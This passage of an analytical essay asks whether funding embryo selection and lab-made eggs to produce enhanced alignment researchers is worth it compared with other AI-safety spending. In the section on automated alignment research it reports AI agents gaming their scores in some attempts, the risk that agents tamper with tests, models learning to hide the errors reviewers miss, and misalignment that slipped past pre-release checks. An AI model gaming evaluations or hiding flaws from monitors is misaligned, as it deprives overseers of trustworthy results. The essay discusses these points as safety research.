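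The test is also of little use for judging large changes. Even if raising everyone's IQ by 3 points would make the world safer, adding a few thousand people 60 points above average might not.

Benson-Tilsen's companion essay also gives a reason why the present level might be special. Laws, schools and social norms have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change could weaken society's ability to control dangerous technology. Clarke (2016) criticises the test more generally, arguing that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise and that they overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof.

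### How they could make things worse

Benson-Tilsen wrote the companion essay to look for reasons he might be wrong. He doesn't believe all the arguments in it, though he says some give him real pause.

His most worrying argument is that enhanced people would speed up theoretical research into new ways of building AI more than they would speed up large training runs, because the research depends more on difficult ideas. Governments can find and regulate training runs, which need huge data centres, but theoretical research needs little more than an ordinary computer.

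Enhanced adults are likely to arrive in time only if a ban on AI development has lasted for decades. The ban would stop training runs, but some enhanced people might find cheaper ways to build AI, which would make the ban easier to break. If they raised the annual risk of the ban collapsing from 2 to 3 per cent, its chance of lasting another ten years would fall from 82 to 74 per cent.

Regulators would gain less from enhancement because they have to persuade politicians and the public, most of whom would be unenhanced, and persuasion takes time and work more than intelligence. To reduce the risk, enhanced people would also have to speed up alignment more than AI development. If they sped up both equally, and alignment was already going to come too late, the catastrophe would happen sooner.

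Another objection is that selection for IQ might make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the self-control. Blogging as tsvibt, he partly answers the objection by arguing that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks too, so more intelligence should improve them. Selection probably would improve them, but by less than it improved test scores, since the polygenic score would target only test scores.

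The effect on AI risk also depends on which parents use embryo selection. People who use a controversial technology on their children may be unusually confident, dismissive of rules and enthusiastic about new technology, and their children may take after them. But people who are worried about AI might also be among the first to use embryo selection, and nobody knows which group would be larger.

The children would also choose their own careers, and very few of the gifted children in the American study went on to publish in computer science. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to morally good people would be impractical and ethically fraught. A programme therefore couldn't reserve it for future safety researchers, and would have to rely on enough of the children choosing that work.

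### How many would have to choose safety?

Suppose that a share a of the enhanced people who go into AI work on safety, and the rest work on making AI more capable. Let s be the amount by which one more safety researcher lowers the risk, and c the amount by which one more capabilities researcher raises it. The net effect is good if

a × s > (1 − a) × c

If half of the enhanced adults who work on AI choose safety and the rest choose capabilities, they reduce the risk overall if each safety researcher does more good than a capabilities researcher does harm. If 1 in 10 choose safety, each has to do more than nine times as much good, and if 1 in 100 do, more than 99 times as much.

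These ratios are easier to meet than they look, because a new researcher makes more difference in a small field. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people work on safety and 50,000 on capabilities, and that adding 1 per cent to the safety workforce lowers the risk by as much as adding 1 per cent to the capabilities workforce raises it. One more safety researcher then changes the risk 50 times as much as one more capabilities researcher, and the net effect is to reduce the risk if a is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent.

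That is also the share of existing researchers in the example who work on safety. Under this assumption, enhanced people lower the risk only if they choose safety more often than today's researchers do. The share needed falls to about 1 per cent if growth in the safety workforce matters twice as much as growth in the capabilities workforce, and rises to about 4 per cent if it matters half as much.

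A ban would make a higher share much more likely, because it would eliminate most of the well-paid jobs in AI development. Without a ban, the pay would attract enhanced people to capabilities work, as it attracts able people now.

The balance changes a lot if safety work requires rarer ability than capabilities work does. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen writes that alignment benefits most from extremely smart people, whereas capabilities research also benefits from somewhat smart ones. The table assumes that useful capabilities work requires an IQ above 145, that useful safety work requires one above 175, and that a tenth of the enhanced people who go into AI choose safety. It shows how much more a safety researcher above 175 would then have to matter than a capabilities researcher.

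| Average IQ of the enhanced group | People above 145 for each one above 175 | How many times more a safety researcher must matter |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | About 1,300 | About 12,000 |
| 130 | About 120 | About 1,100 |
| 160 | About 5 | About 48 |

On these assumptions, single-round selection would almost certainly help AI developers more than it helped alignment researchers. Iterated selection could do more good than harm, provided the scores still predict ability that far above the normal range. The table somewhat overstates the benefit to safety, because it ignores the extra progress that people above 175 would make if they worked on capabilities.

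If alignment doesn't need such rare ability, the threshold of a few per cent applies again and even modest enhancement could help. But then it would be far quicker to recruit some of the millions of people who are already able enough.

### Would enhanced people be harder to align than AI?

The calculation so far assumes that enhanced people are no more dangerous than other researchers. Beren Millidge disputes this and thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than AI.

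He estimates that if each enhanced child cost about $100,000, roughly the present price of IVF with a surrogate mother, a trillion dollars a year would pay for 10 million of them each year. The world spends about that much on AI data centres. Science and the economy would come to depend on these people's decisions, so everyone else would need to be confident that they had good values.

Millidge thinks nobody could be confident of that. People are often selfish, some are skilled at deceiving others, and power tends to corrupt them. He also argues that developers have much more control over an AI than anyone has over a person:

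| | AI | Enhanced people |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers choose the learning method, the rewards and the data | Nobody knows in detail how brains learn values or how genes shape personality |
| Thoughts | Developers can read its written reasoning and examine its internal workings without its noticing | Brain scans reveal little, and people know when someone is scanning them |
| Upbringing | Developers control what it learns from | Children find their own sources and often reject what adults teach them |
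| Mistakes | Developers can pause it, restore an earlier version or retrain it | Nobody can restore an earlier version of a person |
| Success | Developers can copy a well-behaved model exactly | Every person is different |
| Experiments | Developers can train many versions and compare them | Each experiment takes about 20 years and raises serious ethical problems |

Millidge argues that starting out with human values wouldn't make enhanced people easier to align than AI. The values people most want AI to have, such as concern for others, come mainly from culture and language, which AI models also learn from, while the drives people are born with are often selfish. Human values have also changed so much that many past societies would be appalled by ours, so enhanced people's values could drift as well. He concludes that if we can't align AI with all the tools in the table, we have no hope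 of aligning enhanced people. He concedes that there would be decades to prepare, and that the first children would give 10 to 20 years' warning.

Millidge imagines tens of millions of people with IQs of perhaps 300. The best reply is that the proposal might produce only a few thousand enhanced people, most with much lower IQs than that. They couldn't copy themselves, and they would depend on colleagues, employers and courts like everyone else. His argument is a good reason not to hand society over to a new elite, but it is much weaker as an objection to adding a few thousand researchers.

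Enhanced people would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, so even the selfish ones would want to prevent it. This is only limited reassurance, because the people now building AI have the same incentive. They either think the danger is smaller than their critics believe or expect that someone else would build it if they didn't.

The differences between people, which Millidge counts as a disadvantage, can also make a group safer. If a developer runs a million copies of one AI model, they all share any hidden flaw, whereas a thousand people have different flaws and can catch one another's mistakes. That protection would be weaker if the people grew up as a close community. Benson-Tilsen worries that such a group might make the same mistakes about AI and be too confident to notice.

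Developers' control over AI is also less reliable in practice than it appears in the table. AI is easier to inspect than a person, but inspectors can still miss serious problems. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as in those incidents, and says that finding the most worrying behaviour in advance remains difficult.

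### Would human alignment researchers still be needed?

By the time enhanced adults could contribute to alignment research, AI might already be doing it. Chen and colleagues tested how much of this research AI can do now. They gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small AI model with it, and ran the model through three to five tests. It then used the results to choose its next attempt.

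The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, without greatly harming the models' general abilities.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results.

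The researchers acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a chart in Anthropic's summary, the agents close 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on deception and the human researchers close 20 per cent. The human figure is the average of six people's methods, and the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

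The researchers also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If weaker models can reliably align stronger ones, AI companies might not need human researchers to do it. But the scores came from automated audits of the same ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

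The study's main limitation is that an agent needs a score to improve. It can't fix a failure that is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it, and it makes slow progress on failures that appear only after days of work. A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that tried harder to get a high score could tamper with the tests.

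In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute explain why the remaining work may be the most important. Somebody has to decide whether good test results mean that a new AI is safe to release, and people are often wrong about such questions without realising it. Training an AI on human approval teaches it to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, leaving the ones they miss. Later experiments would expose these errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous AI.

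They also worry about evidence that is less independent than it looks. Suppose five safety tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 per cent. But if copies of one model designed all five, the tests might share a flaw that makes them all miss it. If the chance of such a flaw is 10 per cent, the chance that all five miss the AI is more than 10 per cent.

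Enhanced adults could be most useful as judges. They might follow arguments too difficult for today's reviewers, and they wouldn't share an AI's training or its blind spots. A small number could make a real difference, even if AI did nearly all the experiments.

Enhanced adults would have this role in 2071 only if a ban had kept AI close to its present level. Under a ban, unenhanced researchers could start on the hardest problems now, using AI agents like those in the study. Enhanced adults would then be needed only for the problems still unsolved after 45 years.

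## Is this route worth funding as an alignment strategy?

A donor who expects transformative AI within about ten years, and no long ban on it, can probably do more good elsewhere. The proposal would help only in the minority of futures where AI stalls or governments hold it back for decades. Even then, one donation would probably make enhanced adults arrive only months sooner, since companies already fund much of the laboratory work and nobody can shorten childhood. A few neglected experiments might still deserve a small grant.

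### What an earlier arrival is worth

Suppose a donation brings forward the year in which enhanced adults are ready. If AI arrives before the new date, they are too late with or without the donation. If it arrives after the old date, they are in time either way. The donation matters only if AI arrives in between, so

reduction in risk = A × C × E

Here A is the chance that AI arrives between the earlier date and the later one, C is the chance that this AI would cause a catastrophe, and E is the chance that enhanced adults would prevent it. If AI has the same chance h of arriving each year, and the two dates are a and b years away, then

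A = (1 − h)ᵃ − (1 − h)ᵇ

In his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen compares a solution in year 40 with one in year 50. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived is 12.9 per cent by year 40 and 7.7 per cent by year 50, so A, the difference, is about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, A is about 1 point.

He treats these figures as the reduction in existential risk, which amounts to setting C and E to 1. Setting C to 1 roughly matches his view, because he defines AGI as the kind of AI that would probably take over the world soon after its creation. But he doesn't think E is 1, since he calls enhancement an "out", a card player's word for a card that could still rescue a losing hand, and allows that alignment might be too hard even for enhanced people.

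If C is 0.5 and E is 0.1, the 5 points become 0.26 and the 1 point becomes 0.05. A value of 0.1 for E is not especially pessimistic, because the method has to work in people, enough of the children have to choose to work on alignment, and they have to succeed. If each of these conditions has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have been met, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent.

The table applies the formula to the middle arrival date of 2071, using the same values of C and E. The third row assumes a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI stalls because a key idea is missing, after which it has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year. All figures are in percentage points.

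| View of AI | Chance that it arrives between 2061 and 2071 | Risk reduction from arriving ten years earlier | Risk reduction from arriving one year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent a year | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 5 per cent a year | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.026 |
| 10–25 per cent chance of a stall | 0.9–2.3 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.004–0.010 |
| Expert panel with a 2050 median | 8 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

A ban on AI development has the same effect on the calculation as a stall. If a ban would have a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a 10 per cent chance that governments soon agree on one adds as much to A as a 10 per cent chance that a key idea is missing.

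### Could a donation buy ten years?

Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2022), had already given a simpler rule in *The benefit of intervening sooner*. Finishing a plan n years sooner cuts the chance of AI ruin by about f × n, where f is the yearly chance of ruin around the time the plan would finish. He estimated the reduction at n/2 or n/3 percentage points, so finishing ten years sooner would cut the chance by about three to five points.

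The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on three assumptions. One is that f is between 0.33 and 0.5 per cent a year, which is reasonable if AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year and is nearly always catastrophic. In the stall row of the table, with C at 0.5, f is three to ten times lower. Another is that the plan works. *New cause area*, his later pitch to effective altruists (people who try to find the most useful ways to give money and time), concedes that some of the essay's background assumptions are "rather questionable".

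The assumption that matters most to a donor is the size of n. Money can shorten only the 18 years that the middle case allows for making eggs, testing them and reaching the 10,000th birth. Even at the speed of the most favourable estimate, those stages would take ten years, which would save eight. To save ten, a donor would have to beat that estimate. A very large government programme might manage it if regulators cooperated, but a single donation couldn't.

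A donation could plausibly save a year or two by paying for work that will be needed later but that nobody is doing yet, such as learning to make monkey eggs while companies are still working on human ones. This donation would save no time if regulators didn't ask for tests in monkeys, or if monkey eggs proved harder to make than human ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that $10 million brings the arrival of enhanced adults forward by one month. At a hazard of 5 per cent a year, that lowers the risk by about 0.002 percentage points. Among eight billion people, that is roughly 175,000 lives saved in expectation, at $57 each. With a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a stall, the cost is between about $150 and $370 a life.

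These prices compare very well with almost any charity's because this method favors anything that slightly lowers a risk to eight billion people. A more useful comparison is with other ways to lower AI risk, such as alignment research and campaigns for AI regulation. Ten million dollars spent on either would do as much good as enhancement if it lowered the risk by one part in 46,000. A donor who thinks direct work can't achieve even that has a reason to prefer enhancement, but most people who fund AI safety presumably think it can.

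### Who pays for it now

Most of the money for lab-made eggs and sperm comes from people who expect to sell fertility treatment. Paterna was seeking $12 million for its sperm technique. A larger firm agreed to pay up to $1.38 billion for Gameto, though the deal was for a product used in ordinary IVF.

The groups that want the technology because of AI are tiny by comparison. The Berkeley Genomics Project reported in its 2025 funding application that it had raised $0 in the previous 12 months, and Benson-Tilsen was living on his savings. He asked for up to two years' salary and money for contractors and events. He and his co-founder, Rachel Reid, had held three expert talks that year and were planning a summit. In a later appeal, the project said that donors had met its minimum budget, but didn't give a total. It invited anyone considering giving more than $20,000 to consider funding laboratory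 science too.

The organisation publishes the case for the technology, works on ethical guidelines, and tries to bring scientists, investors and donors together. It doesn't do laboratory research. According to its application, the most likely result if it fails is that nothing especially useful happens. The effect of a donation is very hard to estimate, because a summit might lead a good scientist to change fields or might achieve nothing.

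Private investment weakens the case for charity wherever the two would pay for the same thing. If investors will fund work on lab-made human eggs anyway, a donor who adds 5 per cent to their budgets can't expect to save much time. The Berkeley Genomics Project accepts this and says it has no plans to speed up the large existing fields of genetics and reproductive medicine. It says the speculative technologies that come next are the neglected part. University scientists avoid these technologies partly because of the controversy around them, and many funders won't support research on human embryos.

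Repeated selection is probably the best example. IVG's first patients want a genetic child of their own, so a fertility company has little reason to spend years breeding generations of embryos. Yet the large gains that matter for alignment come from repetition. In the discussion of his *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says he aims to let parents give a child an expected IQ of about 175. Ten rounds of selection would reach only about 160 at the conventional direct effect, even if the gains never shrank.

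Donors might therefore determine whether repeated selection ever happens, not just when, which would be worth more. If they raised the chance of it happening by ten percentage points, and the other factors stayed the same, the benefit would equal that of nearly two years of acceleration at a hazard of 5 per cent, and nearly five years if AI's chance of arriving is concentrated in a stall. But they would be funding the most dangerous and least popular version of the technology, which is why investors are staying away.

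### The case from neglect

Benson-Tilsen asks in the *FAQ* whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working to speed up human intelligence amplification. The appeal of being third comes from diminishing returns. If a field's output grows with the logarithm of its size, the Nth person adds about V/N, where V measures how much the field matters. The third person in one field then adds more than the 3,000th in another, unless the larger field matters at least 1,000 times as much.

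The comparison depends on which people it includes. Perhaps only three people were trying to accelerate enhancement because of AI, but far more scientists and company employees work on stem cells, eggs and genetic scores. A new biologist who wants to make human eggs would join this larger group. If that group numbered 300, the advantage over AI safety would be tenfold instead of a thousandfold. The thousandfold figure is closer to right for work on repeated selection, or on how a regulator might judge it.

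He also argues that donors make a collective mistake by choosing separately. Each one decides, perhaps correctly, that AI safety matters more than enhancement, and gives everything to safety. Nobody looks at the total, so enhancement gets almost nothing, even if its first million dollars would do more good than adding another million to a billion already spent on safety. This is a sound reason for somebody to check the total, but it doesn't establish how much enhancement should get, and the right amount could be quite small.

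Benson-Tilsen adds that many people agree enhancement is one of the few real hopes for survival, though they say so more often in private. Private agreement is hard to check, and people may not have reached it very independently, since Benson-Tilsen himself lists deference to Yudkowsky first among his reasons for thinking enhancement would help.

### Should donors prepare for late AI?

TsviBT wrote in 2023 that people should work on what would save the world if AGI came in 20 or 50 years, as well as in ten. His *FAQ* adds that if AGI is five years away and alignment is hard, hardly anything will help. A dollar might therefore do more good if spent preparing for a future with more time, even if that future is less likely.

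Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, supports part of this. It separates the probability of a scenario from leverage, meaning how much good an effort does if that scenario occurs. It compares futures in which AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If automation comes later, donors have more time to build organisations and train people, and the later stages of AI progress will probably be slower, giving institutions more time to respond. But other people will also have had more time to take up the problem, and the AI safety community may have less influence over whoever is leading AI development.

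Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. In its two sets of estimates, that future is 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because very fast progress could let a handful of people seize power. Lowering the takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would then be worth as much as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. Forethought also rates the 2035 future 55 to 90 per cent more valuable than the 2045 one, because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. The researchers admit they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

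Forethought's note advises people who can do useful research immediately to concentrate on early AI, and donors to look nearer 2035. This advice fits poorly with a programme that produces its first few thousand researchers in 2071. A child born in 2027 would be eight in 2035, and even the latest of Forethought's three scenarios comes 11 years before the fast arrival date of 2056. Someone can accept everything in the note and still conclude that the benefits of enhancement would come far too late.

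It does contain one point in enhancement's favour, which is that donors can't always wait until they know they are in a late scenario before starting work for it. Benson-Tilsen predicts that in ten years people will regret not having started in 2026. But a donor who waits until 2036 to see whether AI has stalled will have lost only the time their money would have saved, which is less than ten years because companies will have kept working on lab-made eggs in the meantime.

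### The medical benefits

IVG would help infertile patients whether or not enhanced adults ever worked on AI. Benson-Tilsen also believes that wide use of the strongest genetic methods would save at least hundreds of thousands of lives by preventing disease.

For a health charity, that could be a good enough reason to fund safety studies. It is a weaker reason to spend an AI safety budget, because the patients who would benefit are also the customers who attract private money. The greater the medical demand, the less difference an alignment donor makes to the shared technology. Still, a donor who pays for a reliable test of lab-made eggs will have funded something medically useful even if AI arrives in 2030.

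### Direct work on AI

The same money could fund alignment research instead. Benson-Tilsen argues in the *FAQ* that present researchers have no realistic hope of solving alignment in time. He compares them to ancient Greeks told to reach the moon in 15 years, and says he regrets having spent years on alignment instead of enhancement. If he is right, another hundred million dollars for alignment would achieve very little. But nobody knows whether he is right, and AI agents can already find methods that reduce many known alignment failures. Even a small chance that more money would help is enough for alignment funding to match the figures above.

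However, donors may not have to cut alignment grants to fund enhancement. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled how fast donors should spend their capital to make AI go well. They concluded that donors should collectively spend at least 5 per cent a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. Donors were then spending at most 3 per cent. If large funds are still unspent, a grant for enhancement could come out of savings. But the result also favours spending more on alignment, so it doesn't settle which should get the next dollar.

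This route compares less well with campaigning for a ban on AI. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen himself calls a pause the top priority. Suppose that AI will certainly arrive before 2071 without a ban, and that a ban has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year. If the chance of getting a ban is 10 per cent, bringing enhanced adults forward by a year raises the chance that they arrive in time by 0.08 percentage points. Raising the chance of a ban from 10 to 11 per cent raises the chance that they arrive in time by 0.4 points, about as much as bringing them forward by five years.

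That comparison counts only what a ban does for enhanced adults, not its other benefits. It also changes as a ban becomes more likely. At a 50 per cent chance of a ban, speeding up the biology by a year would be worth about as much as raising that chance by one percentage point. Donors who want both should therefore fund the politics first and the biology later, except for cheap experiments that take many years.

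### Enhancing people who are already adults

Making living adults more intelligent would avoid the 27-year wait for children to grow up and train. Adults can also consent, and the treatment could go to people who have already chosen to work on alignment, so the plan wouldn't depend on enough children choosing that career.

Nobody has a method for enhancing adult brains, and the *FAQ* lists several obstacles. An adult brain has pruned many of its connections and made others harder to change, and the developmental processes that compensate for small changes in a child have finished. The skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes throughout the brain. Researchers can test safety in animals, but not whether a treatment would make a person better at philosophy. They would also have to distinguish real improvement from the effects of practising the tests.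 For brain-computer implants, each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes might take several years. Benson-Tilsen expects the whole effort to take decades unless it gets resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Even if he is right about all of this, an adult method might still be the better bet because it would have a long head start. The table shows how likely an adult method must be to work, as a percentage of the IVG route's likelihood of working, for both to have the same chance of succeeding before AI arrives. The comparison assumes equal gains in ability and an IVG arrival date of 2071.

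| Adult method ready in | AI has a 10 per cent chance a year | 5 per cent | 2 per cent (stall or ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 7 | 28 | 60 |
| 30 years | 21 | 46 | 74 |

If AI is likely to come early, an adult method that takes 20 years to develop needs only 7 per cent of IVG's chance of working to be as good a bet. If AI development stalls or is banned, it needs 60 per cent of IVG's chance, and Benson-Tilsen's preference for the better-understood route makes much more sense. He would fund research on adult methods too. At present, a small exploratory grant for adult methods might teach donors more, because so little is known about which approaches could work at all.

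Carl Shulman, who named iterated embryo selection, considers genetic methods relevant only to bets on late AI, and thinks large gains would be hard to achieve in developed adult brains. In the same comment on *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post about improving human minds to cope with AI, Shulman (2023) also expects that enhanced people could keep up with advanced AI for no more than weeks or months. Their value would have to come from better early decisions, such as those needed to align the first AGI. A delay would therefore matter more, since enhanced people who appear after those decisions couldn't catch up.

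### A much cheaper way to raise IQ

A reader of *New cause area* pointed out that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that works to remove lead from paint and other products, can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Embryo selection costs far more. At the 2016 price of $200 a test, testing 100 embryos costs $20,000 for a gain of about 10.6 points, or nearly $1,900 a point, not counting the cost of the eggs.

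Benson-Tilsen welcomed the comparison but said that he wanted more people of extreme ability, and that lead can be removed only once. A rough calculation supports him on the first point. Suppose $10 million raised the IQ of ten million children by one point each, from an average of 100. Assuming a normal distribution, about 3,300 more of them would score above 145, but only about one more would score above 175. Ten thousand children with an average IQ of 130 would include 13 above 175.

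So a donor who thinks alignment needs many able people should seriously consider funding lead removal, although the children it protects also have to grow up, and many will lack good schools. Embryo selection is the better choice only if the donor thinks alignment needs people with abilities that almost no one has today.

### Eugenics and the reputation of AI safety

The eugenics movement, strongest in the first half of the twentieth century, tried to improve populations by controlling who had children. It led to forced sterilisation in several countries. One reader of *New cause area* argued that reopening the subject damages effective altruists' work in poor countries and drives away members of groups that eugenicists persecuted. The reader also doubted that any effective altruist had the tact to discuss it without doing harm.

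Benson-Tilsen defines eugenics as the belief that some traits are good and others bad for everyone, as judged by people in power. He wants parents to make the choices instead, without pressure from the state or clinics. In the *FAQ* discussion, he proposes using outside auditors to enforce this and doing research to make genetic scores work equally well for all ancestries.

Another reader objected that voters and dictators, not Benson-Tilsen, will decide how people use the technology once it exists, and that groups who see others as genetically inferior have usually treated them badly. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary too much to form a separate group, and that making the technology cheap would stop a small class from keeping it to itself. He concedes that an authoritarian government might select for obedience, and that social pressure could influence parents' choices.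 He doesn't think these dangers come close to outweighing the benefits.

His distinction is real, and it is a reply to people who think any use of genetic selection must be eugenics. It does much less to protect a donor's reputation, because the damage depends on what other people conclude, and they may not read his definitions. He roughly estimates that the public is split 45 to 55 on using the technology to prevent disease and 30 to 70 on using it to raise intelligence.

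Controversy over the grant could easily do more damage to a funder's AI policy work than the grant is worth. Suppose a foundation spends $100 million on AI policy and $1 million on enhancement. If the controversy makes its policy work 1 per cent less effective, it loses $1 million worth of policy work, as much as the whole grant. The risk is greatest for organisations trying to get AI development banned, because they need support from religious and conservative voters, many of whom want selection for intelligence to be illegal. Donors with no role in AI policy would be better placed to fund the biology.

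### Having children for a purpose

Parents who choose an embryo because the world needs alignment researchers might seem to treat the child as a tool. The child also can't consent, as a reader of the *FAQ* pointed out. Benson-Tilsen answers that no children consent to being born or to their parents' other choices before birth. He wants clinics to ask the children for their views once they grow up, so that later parents can learn which choices people resented.

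He answers the charge of using children with what he calls a "motivational firewall". His own reason for working on the technology is AI, but he says in *New cause area* that nobody should use a benefit to humanity to push parents into particular choices. Most parents would want a healthy or clever child for ordinary reasons and might never have heard of alignment, and their children would owe nothing to the technology's funders.

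That is a good answer for the parents, but it leaves the donors with a dilemma, because the strategy works only if enough of the children go into AI safety. Special schools and scholarships could raise the number, but they would also bring back the pressure that the firewall is supposed to prevent. Leaving the children alone respects their freedom but makes it less certain that the donation will achieve its purpose. Even Benson-Tilsen writes in the *FAQ* discussion that he hopes many children will want to serve those who come after them. He imagines a mildly enhanced 15-year-old as camp counsellor to strongly enhanced six-year-olds, a friendly arrangement that still gives the older child a role in the programme.

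Some readers also worried about the children's happiness. One suspected, from people they had known, that genes for intelligence work partly by making people less content. In response to a similar worry, Benson-Tilsen said that higher intelligence generally goes with fewer mental disorders, and that the main exception is a slight link to autism. That is reassuring about the normal range of intelligence, but nobody has evidence about people far outside it.

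### Which beliefs would justify a grant

Funding this route is hard to justify for somebody who is nearly sure that AI will arrive before 2040 and that governments won't stop it. On that view, the enhanced adults have so little chance of arriving first that the neglect of the field and the size of the stakes make little difference. The route is also a poor use of alignment money for anyone who thinks today's researchers, helped by AI, can do the work if they get more time.

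The route is a much better bet for people who share Benson-Tilsen's 2023 forecast, which gives a 40 to 45 per cent chance that AGI arrives in the 45-year period starting 10 to 15 years after the forecast. On those numbers, each year saved is worth almost 1 percentage point of probability, before allowing for C and E. They must also believe that alignment needs extremely rare ability, that repeated selection can safely produce it, and that enough of the children would choose safety work. More funding won't make up for any of these beliefs being badly wrong.

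Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably support the same research while expecting AI very soon, because they want governments to halt AI first. On their view, most of the money should go towards getting a ban while one remains unlikely. If governments agreed to a ban that looked likely to last, producing enhanced adults sooner would become one of several good uses for the time, and governments could fund it on a scale that private donors can't.

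A small grant is a defensible hedge for a donor who puts the chance of a decades-long stall or ban at 10 to 25 per cent. The grant should go to work that takes years and that investors are neglecting, such as making monkey eggs in the lab or finding a reliable test for the chemical marks on lab-made human eggs. Both would also help infertile patients, and neither requires anyone to select a child for intelligence.
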